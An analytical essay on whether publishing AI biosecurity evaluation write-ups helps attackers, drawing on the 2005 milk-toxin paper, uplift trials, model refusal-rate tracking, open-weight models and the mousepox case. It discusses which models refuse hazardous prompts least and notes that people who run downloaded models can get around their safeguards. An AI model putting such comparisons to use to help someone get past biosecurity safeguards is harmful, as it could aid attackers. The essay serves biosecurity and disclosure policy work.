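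Other work that looks relevant addresses different questions. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues for publishing evaluation tasks and results, but the downside it considers is faster investment in AI, not misuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* favours publication because it lets outsiders check and improve the tests, but lists the release of dangerous information as a downside, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations.

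*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or had limited methods, and that the evidence at the time didn't support the popular concerns about AI models. Models have improved a great deal since then. In any case, doubts about models don't apply directly to write-ups. Someone who thinks AI models are little use to attackers can't also argue that attackers could get a write-up's contents from those models, and so has to defend premise 1 from the literature alone.

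Evaluators act as if some of what they could publish could be harmful. One of SecureBio's reasons for withholding material is that it falls within the organisation's "BioTIER refusal set", presumably a collection of requests that AI models should refuse. If so, a model with good safeguards shouldn't provide the same material, and an attacker would have to get it from the literature or from a model with weaker safeguards.

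### The milk paper of 2005

Two decades ago, scientists and officials had a very similar argument about a paper on food security. In *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply* (2005), Lawrence Wein, a professor at Stanford's business school, and the graduate student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if a terrorist put a toxin into the American milk supply. They concluded that an attack could poison a very large number of people if terrorists could obtain enough of the toxin, and that testing milk during processing could eliminate the threat cheaply. Like an AI evaluation, the paper described a danger to get people to prevent it.

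Wein had discussed the work with officials and the dairy industry in autumn 2004, according to Fox News' *Terrorists May Target Milk Supply*, and had sent the paper to a health department official who asked for it. He heard nothing back and assumed there was no problem. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. Then Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the academy not to publish it, calling it a "road map for terrorists". He objected that it gave too much detail about weak points in how companies collect, process and distribute milk.

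The journal delayed publication while the academy talked to the department, but journalists already had copies, and Wein described the scenario in the *New York Times* on 30 May. PNAS published the paper on 28 June without any substantive changes (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*, *Nature*).

Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued in an editorial explaining the decision that terrorists would learn nothing useful about the minimum amount of toxin. This is consistent with Wein and Liu's statement that scientific uncertainty prevented them from calculating it. Alberts could find nothing else important to a terrorist that wasn't "immediately available to anyone" with access to the web. His editorial asserts premise 1 and hints at premise 2.

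Alberts also had reasons for publishing that someone could accept even if they thought the paper would help attackers. Many of the government's guidelines for protecting food were voluntary, and he thought that alerting the public and state governments would improve compliance. Open publication would also let other scientists criticise and refine the analysis. That same month, a commission of scientists and former security officials accepted that adversaries might benefit from open research but judged the risk worth taking, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2005).

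Wein said that anybody could find the information on Google in 30 seconds. When the political scientist Henry Farrell quoted this in a blog post, *Protecting the nation’s milk supply* (Farrell 2005), one commenter asked whether anyone had checked, and another, John Quiggin, tried it. After about 75 seconds Quiggin found a passage suggesting that terrorists might use the same toxin to contaminate food or drink, but probably wouldn't cause mass casualties. He had found the general idea, but not the supply chain analysis that worried the department. He also knew what to search for because he had just read about the paper, while an attacker starting from nothing would have had to think of milk first.

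The department's spokesman, Marc Wolfson, objected to the information "being packaged the way it was", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005). He could object to this even if each fact was already on the web. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, a later article on security policy, similarly defines information as sensitive if it might be useful to terrorists and they would find it much harder, or impossible, to assemble on their own. Its definition includes published assessments of vulnerabilities. Alberts and Wolfson could therefore both have been right. Deciding between them required evidence about whether attackers would have assembled the facts themselves, and neither offered much.

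Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association raised a different objection in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). He complained that these debates always seem to end with somebody saying that terrorists already know everything in the article. He thought this overlooked copycats, including misguided or mentally ill people who don't fit the usual picture of a terrorist. He cited research by Ray Surette on several kinds of copycat criminal, one of which already intends to commit a crime and takes the method from the media. Such people would be exceptions to the dilemma if they could carry out the method. But the examples are mostly crimes like car theft, which need far less skill than making a toxin, and Detlefsen himself quoted a passage stating that the relationship between media coverage and copycat crime was unknown.

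Detlefsen also said that the scenario was "neither novel nor new", but unlike Alberts, he meant that government scientists had studied it in the 1950s and regulators had raised it with the industry in 2002. Some of the research on milk had never become public. The fact that defenders have known about a danger for fifty years is no evidence that attackers know about it.

People on both sides sometimes assume that attackers are all well informed. In June 2005 a US congressman, Roscoe Bartlett, told the House of Representatives that hardly any Americans knew much about electromagnetic pulse attacks, but that "100 percent of our potential enemies" knew all about them. He wanted to raise the alarm, but his assumption was the same as the one in premise 2.

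The paper's most sceptical critics were Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, and George Smith of GlobalSecurity.org. In a rejoinder that FAS posted online, they agreed with the academy that the paper was not a road map, but for nearly the opposite reason. Wein had pointed to a manual on jihadist websites as a sign that terrorists could make the toxin. Leitenberg and Smith had a copy, and found that it explained an essential early step only in the most general terms. The rest required sophisticated equipment, special reagents and substantial experience. Professionals in America's weapons programme, which ended in 1969, had needed many person-years for the early step alone.

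So Alberts defended publication by arguing that the information was already public, while Leitenberg and Smith argued that public information wasn't enough. Their argument is safer for a sceptic, because it would hold even if the paper had contained something new. They also argued that three of Wein's assumptions could each be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so the true number of victims might be a billionth of his estimate. That is the extreme case, in which all three errors point the same way, but it still supports Alberts's view that outside criticism improves this kind of analysis.

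No such attack on the milk supply is known to have followed. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, because these attacks are so rare that even a large proportional increase in the risk would probably have gone unnoticed.

### What evidence would test each premise

Researchers could check whether the contents of a particular write-up are already public by going through it passage by passage, searching the literature and questioning current AI models. Quiggin's search shows one way this check can go wrong, because searchers who have seen the write-up know what to look for. A fairer test would give searchers only the attacker's goal and see what they find.

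Whether people who can use the information would have found it without the report depends on who they are. The best evidence would come from giving people with relevant training a harmless version of the problem, without the write-up, and recording what they miss. Histories of real weapons projects could also help, especially where they show what the attackers had read and which public sources they overlooked. The argument also assumes that novices could not use the information, which researchers could test by giving it to them directly and seeing what they can do with it.

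Premise 4 is right that a document can't contain laboratory equipment. But whether a lack of equipment, skill or secrecy holds somebody back depends on who they are, since a scientist with a laboratory job may already have all three. Laboratory trials can measure how much skill matters, but evidence about materials and secrecy has to come mostly from past attempts, and it needs regular updating as laboratory work gets cheaper and easier.

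## What literature, forums and AI models already supply

The sceptical argument depends on the contents of a write-up already being public, but "public" can mean three things: that the information exists somewhere anyone is free to look, that a particular person is likely to find it, or that this person can tell it is right.

Suppose someone is restoring a 1960s car that keeps stalling, and the fix is in a 2009 post on an owners' forum. The owner still has to find the thread, which is hard without knowing the name of the faulty part. The thread may also contain twenty other confident suggestions, which would take months to try. A mechanic who points out the right reply saves the owner a lot of time without adding anything that wasn't already on the internet.

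If a novice has a 40% chance of finding a published fact and then a 50% chance of recognising it as right, the novice has only a 20% chance of ending up with it in a usable form, because the two chances multiply. That is the figure for novices in the invented example of the Goldilocks zone. A write-up that names the source and confirms that it is right could raise both chances close to 100% for its readers.

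Even specialists often fail to find what they need. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own areas. The test covers practical know-how, some of which may never have been published, so the low score may partly reflect answers that weren't public. It still casts some doubt on the assumption that skilled people will find whatever they could use.

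Recognising the right answer is a separate difficulty. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They found that, at one step, nearly all the AI-assisted novices who ordered materials included the right ones, but almost half then used a wrong combination.

### Why evaluators compare models with the internet

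Early studies of AI and biological weapons mostly ignored the difference between the information a model can provide and what it adds to public sources. In 2023 Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic and got worrying answers within an hour. Later that year Gopal and colleagues had volunteers put similar questions to a downloadable model and to a copy without safeguards. Neither study included a comparison group with only internet access.

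Critics objected that the volunteers might have learned just as much from a search engine. Someone who worked at SecureBio agreed that none of the papers showed that the models of the time increased the risk, and said it would be exciting to see the second experiment repeated with a group that had no AI model. Comparing a model with a less restricted copy of itself shows what the safeguards do, but not how much either version adds to what people can already find in a library.

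Two studies in 2024 included a comparison group that used only the internet. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to write plans for a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two AI models as well. Across 36 participants with varying expertise, they found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

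OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that was more likely to answer questions. On a ten-point scale, answers from people with access to the model scored higher on average for accuracy, by 0.88 points among the doctorate holders and 0.25 among the students. They also scored higher for completeness, by 0.82 and 0.41 points. These gains were not statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

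Both results supported the view that models added little to what people could find themselves. The models tested are now very old, and the same kind of comparison gave quite different results two years later.

### Novices with the web and novices with models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them. "In silico" means that people did the work entirely on a computer.

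The researchers recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without AI models, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, usually on a single long computing task.

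People working without models could use the web, with AI search summaries turned off. The others could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released partway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could also check one model's answer against another's, as a real attacker presumably would. Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer and their confidence in it.

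Four of the eight task sets were collections of questions from SecureBio, on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and very rare expert knowledge. Two were well-known public benchmarks: LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard questions. The last two were a group of three coding tasks and one long virology problem. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for some questions to 13 hours for the virology problem.

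Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without access to models.

| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
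|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90. Experts also scored higher on the molecular biology test, at 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models.

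The low scores without models are at least as relevant to write-ups. People without models could use the whole web, apart from its AI features, and got about one virology question in twenty right. The tests gave full marks only for picking out every correct statement from a list, so random guessing would score about 6% with four statements and much less with ten. The scores of people without models stayed largely flat as they kept working, while those of people with models rose on most of the tests.

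So novices can fail to extract information from the web even after a long search. The gap may overstate how much published information they missed, though, because a model may sometimes have worked out answers that nobody had published. The participants also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and an attacker might search harder. All the results on the written tests came from only ten people, although each answered many questions.

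The study also found that when participants were 100% confident in an answer, those without models were right only about 35% of the time, and those with models about 45%. Access to AI therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but left them much too confident. On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly double the score of novices with models. Novices must often have failed to ask for a correct answer, or seen one and not used it.

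Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of responses that corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, though the estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. They think that catching mistakes may explain the improvement better than explanation or information gathering does. If they are right, models help people recognise good information as well as find it. A specialist's published verdict on which of a model's answers were correct could still be useful to someone who has the answers but doesn't know which to trust.

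### When everyone had the right paper

Models made no detectable difference on the long virology problem. Participants first spent up to two hours with the key published paper on the method they would need. Those without models then scored 58.2%, and those with models scored 53.4%.

Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper explains this, because people then only had to interpret it. On the other tasks, where the models helped a great deal, people first had to find the right source. If this explanation is right, much of the models' help to novices on those tasks was in finding sources, and one well-chosen public paper can replace much of that help.

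This experiment comes about as close as any published one to testing the value of a pointer, though it wasn't designed to. Everyone who attempted the problem had the paper, so we don't know how much the paper raised scores. The 58.2% also can't be compared with the 5.1% on the virology test, because the long problem gave marks for partly correct work and the participants were different. The choice of participants alone probably doesn't explain why the models made no difference, since people from the same group of 47 gained a lot from models on the coding tasks.

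The sample was also very small, with only about 15 people doing the long problem. If their scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented but reasonable figure), the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 28 points either way. The models' effect could then be anywhere from a 33-point drop in scores to a 23-point rise, which would be about as large as the rise on the virology test.

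The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, which removed three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. Since all participants had the same instructions, this affects the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between the two groups of people. Refusals are a more serious problem. When the researchers gave the task to four models on their own, two refused most or all of it. If the models also refused to help the participants, the two groups may have scored alike because one of them got little help, rather than because of the paper.

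A write-up would usually give readers less than these participants received. The participants had the full paper, chosen by people who knew the solution, and time set aside to study it. If a system card only mentioned that a line of research was relevant, the reader would have much more left to do.

People who worry about write-ups can reasonably conclude from this that knowing which public source to read may help a lot. Sceptics can point out that the models that attempted the same task alone were not given the paper, but they had web access and consistently found and cited the appropriate literature. A pointer that would have saved a novice days of searching in 2020 may save very little time for someone who can ask a model to search.

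### What happens when a model won't answer

What models contribute to the baseline depends on whether they answer. Suppose a fact is in print and an attacker has a chance s of getting it in usable form by ordinary searching, and a chance m of getting it from a model. If the two are independent, the chance of having it without the write-up is

c = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − m)

With the novice's 20% for s, and an invented 70% for m, c is 76%. The write-up can then help at most the remaining 24% of such readers. If good safeguards cut m to 5%, c falls to 24%, and the write-up could supply the fact to the other 76%. The content of the write-up is identical in both cases. (Someone who searches badly probably questions models badly too, so the true values of c would be somewhat lower.)

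Sceptics who call a passage harmless because AI models already contain the information are assuming that the models will also provide it. Zhang and colleagues found that most participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting potentially hazardous information from them, despite the safeguards. But the study used models from mid-2025, and some developers have since tightened their safeguards a great deal.

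SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models from ten developers, using 398 prompts that specialists think a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 about harmless biology that it should answer. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the hazardous prompts and the most cautious refused almost all of them. So whether a sentence in a report tells readers anything new could depend on which model they use.

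When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model generally withheld practical detail but still offered high-level direction, including search terms for finding published methods. SecureBio's specialists thought this probably limited how much the model helped novices but might benefit experienced people, who can do more with general direction. The test version lacked one layer of filtering, so the public version may have revealed less. Even so, safeguards that block instructions don't necessarily block the general pointers that make up much of a cautious write-up.

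Safeguards change after release as well. SecureBio now repeats its refusal test regularly and reports the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused close to 99% of the hazardous prompts throughout October and early November, while the figure for xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the same period. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added a filter. Checking a draft against current models therefore shows only what they will output that week. If the developers then tighten their safeguards, a passage that was redundant when published can become useful to an attacker.

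Evaluators have another reason to be careful, because they often see versions of a model that the public never sees. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it had access to an unreleased variant without biological safeguards. A long quotation from such a variant would give readers something they couldn't get by asking the released model, but a score alone would not.

### Models that anyone can download

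Safeguards on a company's own service matter less if an attacker can use something else. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its trained parameters, so other people can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies that people already have, so the baseline can't fall below what these models provide. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to be probably the most capable of its kind when Z.ai released it in June 2026.

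Open-weight models also tend to refuse less in the first place. In SecureBio's test of 52 models, even the most cautious of them refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

How much of a write-up open-weight models could replace depends on how good they are at biology. Nobody seems to have published a precise figure, in months, for how far they trail the best closed models in biology alone. The closest estimate is from SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported these results second-hand in August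 2026.

Estimates of the general gap are more exact but don't agree very well:

- GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, by CAISI's measurements. That is a lag of about six months.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI had estimated a lag of about eight months in April.
- The research organisation Epoch AI put the gap at about four months, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, which cautions that this uses a generous definition of catching up.
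- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the gap in the title.

Some evidence suggests that the gap in biology is no wider. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI found its open-weight model only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of practical biological know-how. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

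*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small, informal test that put a harmless question about a laboratory technique to several models and had an expert colleague grade the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85% at their highest settings. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. With one question and one grader, the test is weak evidence of which model is better, but the person asking could easily get a good answer from another model after the refusal.

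If open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months in biology, the longest of these estimates, the best open-weight models in December 2026 should be roughly as capable as closed models were in April. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 that month, and it scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. The o3 model, which many of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could use, had scored 43.8%. So people can now probably download a model that answers virology questions better than the models that raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%. This assumes that the general lag applies to biology and that the downloaded model works as well for an amateur as for a tester.

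It also assumes that doing well on a test means being useful to an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether a downloadable model gives an adversary anything beyond published sequences and search tools. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models add a great deal on questions and computer-based tasks, but it is much less clear whether they do so across an entire project.

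How much a write-up adds for a given reader depends on which of these substitutes that reader would use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which is about releasing open-weight models, recommends naming the groups a decision would affect and listing each group's other sources before claiming that a restriction delays anyone. The same exercise would suit evaluators. A novice may try only a well-known chatbot with strong safeguards, and may give up when it refuses. A trained group is more likely to know that downloadable models exist and to be able to judge their answers. A passage could then be redundant for the trained group but new to the novice, who is less able to use it.

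If a passage contains only what a capable model could say, withholding it probably delays attackers by months. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index of biological ability on which leading models keep improving even when refusals count against them, and open-weight models have so far followed closely behind. But the delay for a particular attacker needn't match the gap between those models' release dates. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes, the time an actor takes to switch to a substitute is a separate quantity, and someone who doesn't know what to ask may not benefit from a better model.

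## Which parts of a write-up could be new to an attacker

A score for a new AI model is always new information, because nobody had tested that model before, but it doesn't tell an attacker how to do anything. A sentence naming the right published method could save a beginner weeks of searching, even though it contains nothing new. A check of a write-up therefore needs to cover both whether its contents were already public and whether an attacker could use any new parts.

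### How the AI industry ranks the parts

The AI industry has its own ranking in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three tiers by who should see them:

- The public can see the research question, an outline of the methods, who took part, which models the evaluators tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations.
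- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, can also see fully specified threat scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, and how the evaluators enhanced the model to get its best performance.
- Only people who need it, such as the model's developer or national security agencies, should see specific weaknesses in a model, specialised training data and private question sets.

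This ranking comes from expert discussions and the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies. Nobody measured how much each item would help an attacker. The ranking is also deliberately cautious. An item goes into a wider tier only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe, so some items in the second tier may be harmless. Many of the experts wanted evaluators to publish how they had enhanced a model, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier.

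The tier of many items can change with the results. If a model has a dangerous ability, the Forum suggests that evaluators might publish little more than an overall level of risk. Some experts want extra openness when evaluators claim that a model lacks such an ability. Basing disclosure on the results makes more sense for information about the model, such as a way to misuse it, than for information about the test. A question set that contains a lot of unpublished practical knowledge is just as useful to an attacker if the model got every question wrong.

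Two years before the Forum published its tiers, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned about four kinds of material: results, question sets, techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and models that evaluators have trained to be dangerous. A result could encourage people to invest in a new kind of weapon by showing that it is possible. A question set is a risk partly because other people could train their own models on it, so a list of answers might be useful to an attacker who would never bother to read it.

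They advise being especially careful with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. This seems like a good rule for the rest of a write-up too. If evaluators got something by trying the obvious approach, an attacker could probably get it the same way.

The STREAM standard calls for more openness than the Forum does. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to publish the threat scenario and a reasonably detailed account of how they drew out the model's abilities, while the Forum would keep the details of both within trusted networks. Under STREAM, developers would leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This keeps the details from attackers while showing readers that someone independent has seen them.

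### Scores, set-up and threat scenarios

Scores mainly help an attacker choose a model. SecureBio's repeated refusal tests, for example, show which well-known models refuse the fewest hazardous requests. An attacker could learn this by sending several models a few requests, but each request might draw a developer's attention to their account, so a published ranking spares them some of that risk. The Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards, but it allows evaluators to name a model that is already public, because outside experts may then be able to help fix the problem.

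An outline of the method adds very little. An attacker might learn from it that evaluators used a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge or compared two groups of volunteers, but these details don't explain how to carry out an attack.

The model's set-up may be more useful to an attacker, who could copy it. A prompt or set of tools that improves a model's answers in a test would probably also improve them for somebody running an open-weight model at home. Most of these techniques are standard, and anyone can read about them in developers' guides. For the exceptions, the Forum suggests publishing more general details, such as how many hours the evaluators spent or whether they gave the model tools. Readers can then judge how hard the evaluators tried without being able to repeat what they did.

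A detailed threat scenario is the part of a write-up most likely to show an attacker where to focus. It usually describes one route chosen from many and identifies the bottleneck. That choice of route may appear nowhere else, even if every fact in the scenario comes from a published paper.

How much time a shortlist of approaches saves depends on how many the attacker would otherwise have tried. Suppose there are 20 plausible approaches, only one works, and each takes two weeks to check. An attacker who tries them in random order needs 21 weeks on average to find the right one. If a write-up gives a shortlist of four that includes the right one, the average falls to five weeks. If the shortlist leaves it out, the attacker wastes eight weeks before starting on the other 16, and the average rises to 25 weeks.

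With these numbers, the shortlist saves time on average if it has more than a 20% chance of including the right approach, which is the chance for four approaches picked at random. A scenario can therefore help an attacker even if its shortlist usually leaves out the right approach, as long as the shortlist is better than a random one.

But an attacker could also ask a current AI model for a shortlist, so publishing the experts' list adds something only if it is better than the model's. Many published scenarios are too general to shorten an attacker's search. The example in the STREAM standard lists specialised laboratory technique as a major barrier, which most biology students could guess.

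### Question sets and their answers

One sample question reveals very little, especially if the evaluators have removed the name of the organism. A full set of questions with answers could reveal a lot or almost nothing, depending on where the answers came from.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry. Its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. Ho and Berg say it tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way, with many questions that resemble a science quiz. An attacker who found the answers would mostly get information that is also in textbooks. The choice of topics might suggest what to look up, but a list of more than a thousand questions doesn't narrow the search much.

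LAB-Bench, the test of practical research skills, also relies on published material. For one part, the test-makers introduced mistakes into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. The correct answer is the original protocol, which, as Ho and Berg point out, an attacker could look up.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions whose answers were meant to be impossible to find on the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and mostly learned by doing. If the answers are in fact impossible to find online, the answer key would be new to the public record.

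The answer key to the virology test doesn't appear to be public. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, kept the answers to their tests from the staff who ran their trial. The only exceptions they mention are LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, because those two were publicly released. The public gets a description of the virology test, some example questions and the scores.

The test gives no credit for partly correct answers, so experts' low average score of 22.1% makes the answer key look more valuable than it probably is. Suppose a question has six statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the expert gets all six right only about 22% of the time. This expert already knows more than three-quarters of the key and would gain mainly by learning which of their beliefs are wrong.

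Current models can reproduce even more of it. On the same assumptions, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% would mean judging 92% of the statements correctly. The public can't use the unfiltered version that got this score, but some downloadable models also do well. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model for programming that scored roughly as well as the experts on 101 text-only questions from the test. A July 2026 version of the test has 107 text-only questions, on which experts averaged 21.1%, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* places the open-weight model Beam among the best performers.

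A good model can sometimes work out an answer that is missing from the literature. This supports the sceptical argument, which depends on the information being available from either the literature or a model. The answer key could still show someone which of a model's answers to trust, if it covered the same problem, but it becomes less useful for this as models improve. Evaluators would still have to keep it private to stop developers from training models to pass the test.

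People do find test questions once they are online. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found specific questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full on the web. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because they thought few of its questions were affected, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

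The participants were novices, so finding a posted question evidently doesn't take much expertise. But they knew its exact wording, which makes searching easy. An attacker would have to describe a failed experiment in their own words and might never find a benchmark that contains the answer. An AI model that searches by meaning would be more likely to find it.

### One published paper, item by item

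Hong and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation Active Site, ran a laboratory trial whose tasks model how someone might make a virus from a known genetic sequence. That subject is about as sensitive as a public evaluation's can be, so their paper is a good one to check for new information. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended.

| Item in the paper | What a reader learns | Where else it is available |
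|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Scientists can make a virus from its genetic sequence | Published research from more than 20 years ago |
| The five tasks | The work involves measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA | University courses, laboratory manuals and videos |
| The virus | The researchers used a harmless one as a stand-in | A large scientific literature |
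| Success criteria | How accurate, pure or plentiful a result had to be | Mostly manuals and product instructions, though the researchers chose the exact cut-offs |
| The AI models | Which models participants used, and that their safety filters were off | Developers' announcements, except for the filters |
| Where people struggled | Which steps stopped novices, and where models gave wrong answers | Partly the experience of people who teach these techniques |
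| Statistics and computer code | How the researchers analysed the results | Nowhere else, but it is no use for an attack |

The paper names standard techniques without describing how to carry them out. The participants got only broad goals, not instructions. The researchers also kept the five tasks biologically separate, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous.

Only the information about where people struggled is both new and possibly useful. An attacker might use it to decide which skill to practise first or which step to pay someone else to do. An experienced technician could probably give similar advice, but an attacker might not want to ask one. The information would be less reliable for a different virus, since the difficult steps might not be the same.

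The study's logs of participants' conversations with the models could have been more helpful to an attacker, because they would show what kinds of question produced useful answers when the safety filters were off. The paper's data and code statements link to the registered plans and the analysis code, but not to these conversations. Deciding whether to publish a study therefore includes deciding which files to release with it.

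An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, had a representative on the board. The Forum recommends in its own tiers that detailed methods for uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private, but this paper includes several pages of them.

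The harmless virus probably explains the difference. The researchers had removed most of the danger when they designed the experiment, so they could describe their methods without giving instructions for making a weapon. The board's approval is some evidence that the paper is safe, since its members knew the subject and could have objected. But the paper doesn't include their reasons, and nobody tested whether reading it would help an attacker.

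### When a result looks obvious afterwards

An evaluation might also produce a scientific discovery, for instance if a model designs something new and researchers test it. A sceptic could argue that the discovery followed from earlier work, so any capable attacker would have predicted it. Biologists had this argument about a paper on mousepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that doesn't endanger people.

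Australian researchers were trying to develop an infectious contraceptive to control wild mice. They gave the mousepox virus a gene that affects the immune system, and found that the altered virus killed 60% of infected mice, even in a strain with natural resistance. It also killed vaccinated mice. When the *Journal of Virology* published the work in February 2001, critics feared that somebody would try the same thing with smallpox.

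*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, defended the paper's publication. The committee argued that the techniques were simple and widely published, and that earlier research had shown the same gene making a related virus more virulent. It thought the paper contained little technical information that wasn't already available, and that scientists could have predicted the increase in virulence.

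The Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study* reports that Ron Jackson, one of the Australian researchers, also pointed to four earlier papers on pox viruses carrying the gene. Lewis and colleagues recount that another group at the same institution agreed the result was predictable, but thought this meant nobody should have attempted the experiment.

A result can seem obvious afterwards and still have been new. The people best placed to predict this result did not expect it. Jackson and his colleagues told their reviewers beforehand that they might create a virus lethal to the mice, but that this was unlikely because previous test mice had been resistant. The two bodies that reviewed the proposal raised no concerns beyond routine containment. Even the National Research Council's committee called the deaths of vaccinated mice "somewhat surprising".

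The paper's methods were already public, and so was some evidence that the gene could make this kind of virus more dangerous. The one new finding was that the altered virus could overcome vaccination. Some people suggested cutting the methods section, but this would have removed material already in the literature and kept the new finding, which fits in a sentence. Evaluators could make the same mistake by removing a standard protocol from a report but leaving in an expert's conclusion about which approach works.

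Confirmation that an idea works is useful even to someone who has already thought of it. Suppose an attacker reads the earlier papers, gives the idea a 20% chance of working and needs a year to test it. They have an 80% chance of wasting the year. A published positive result removes much of that risk, although success in mice wouldn't prove that the idea works with a human virus. Lewis and colleagues consider the mousepox result a major help to a motivated attacker. They also report that some experts thought the paper helped defenders, because it prompted work on drugs that could treat smallpox when a vaccine wasn't enough.

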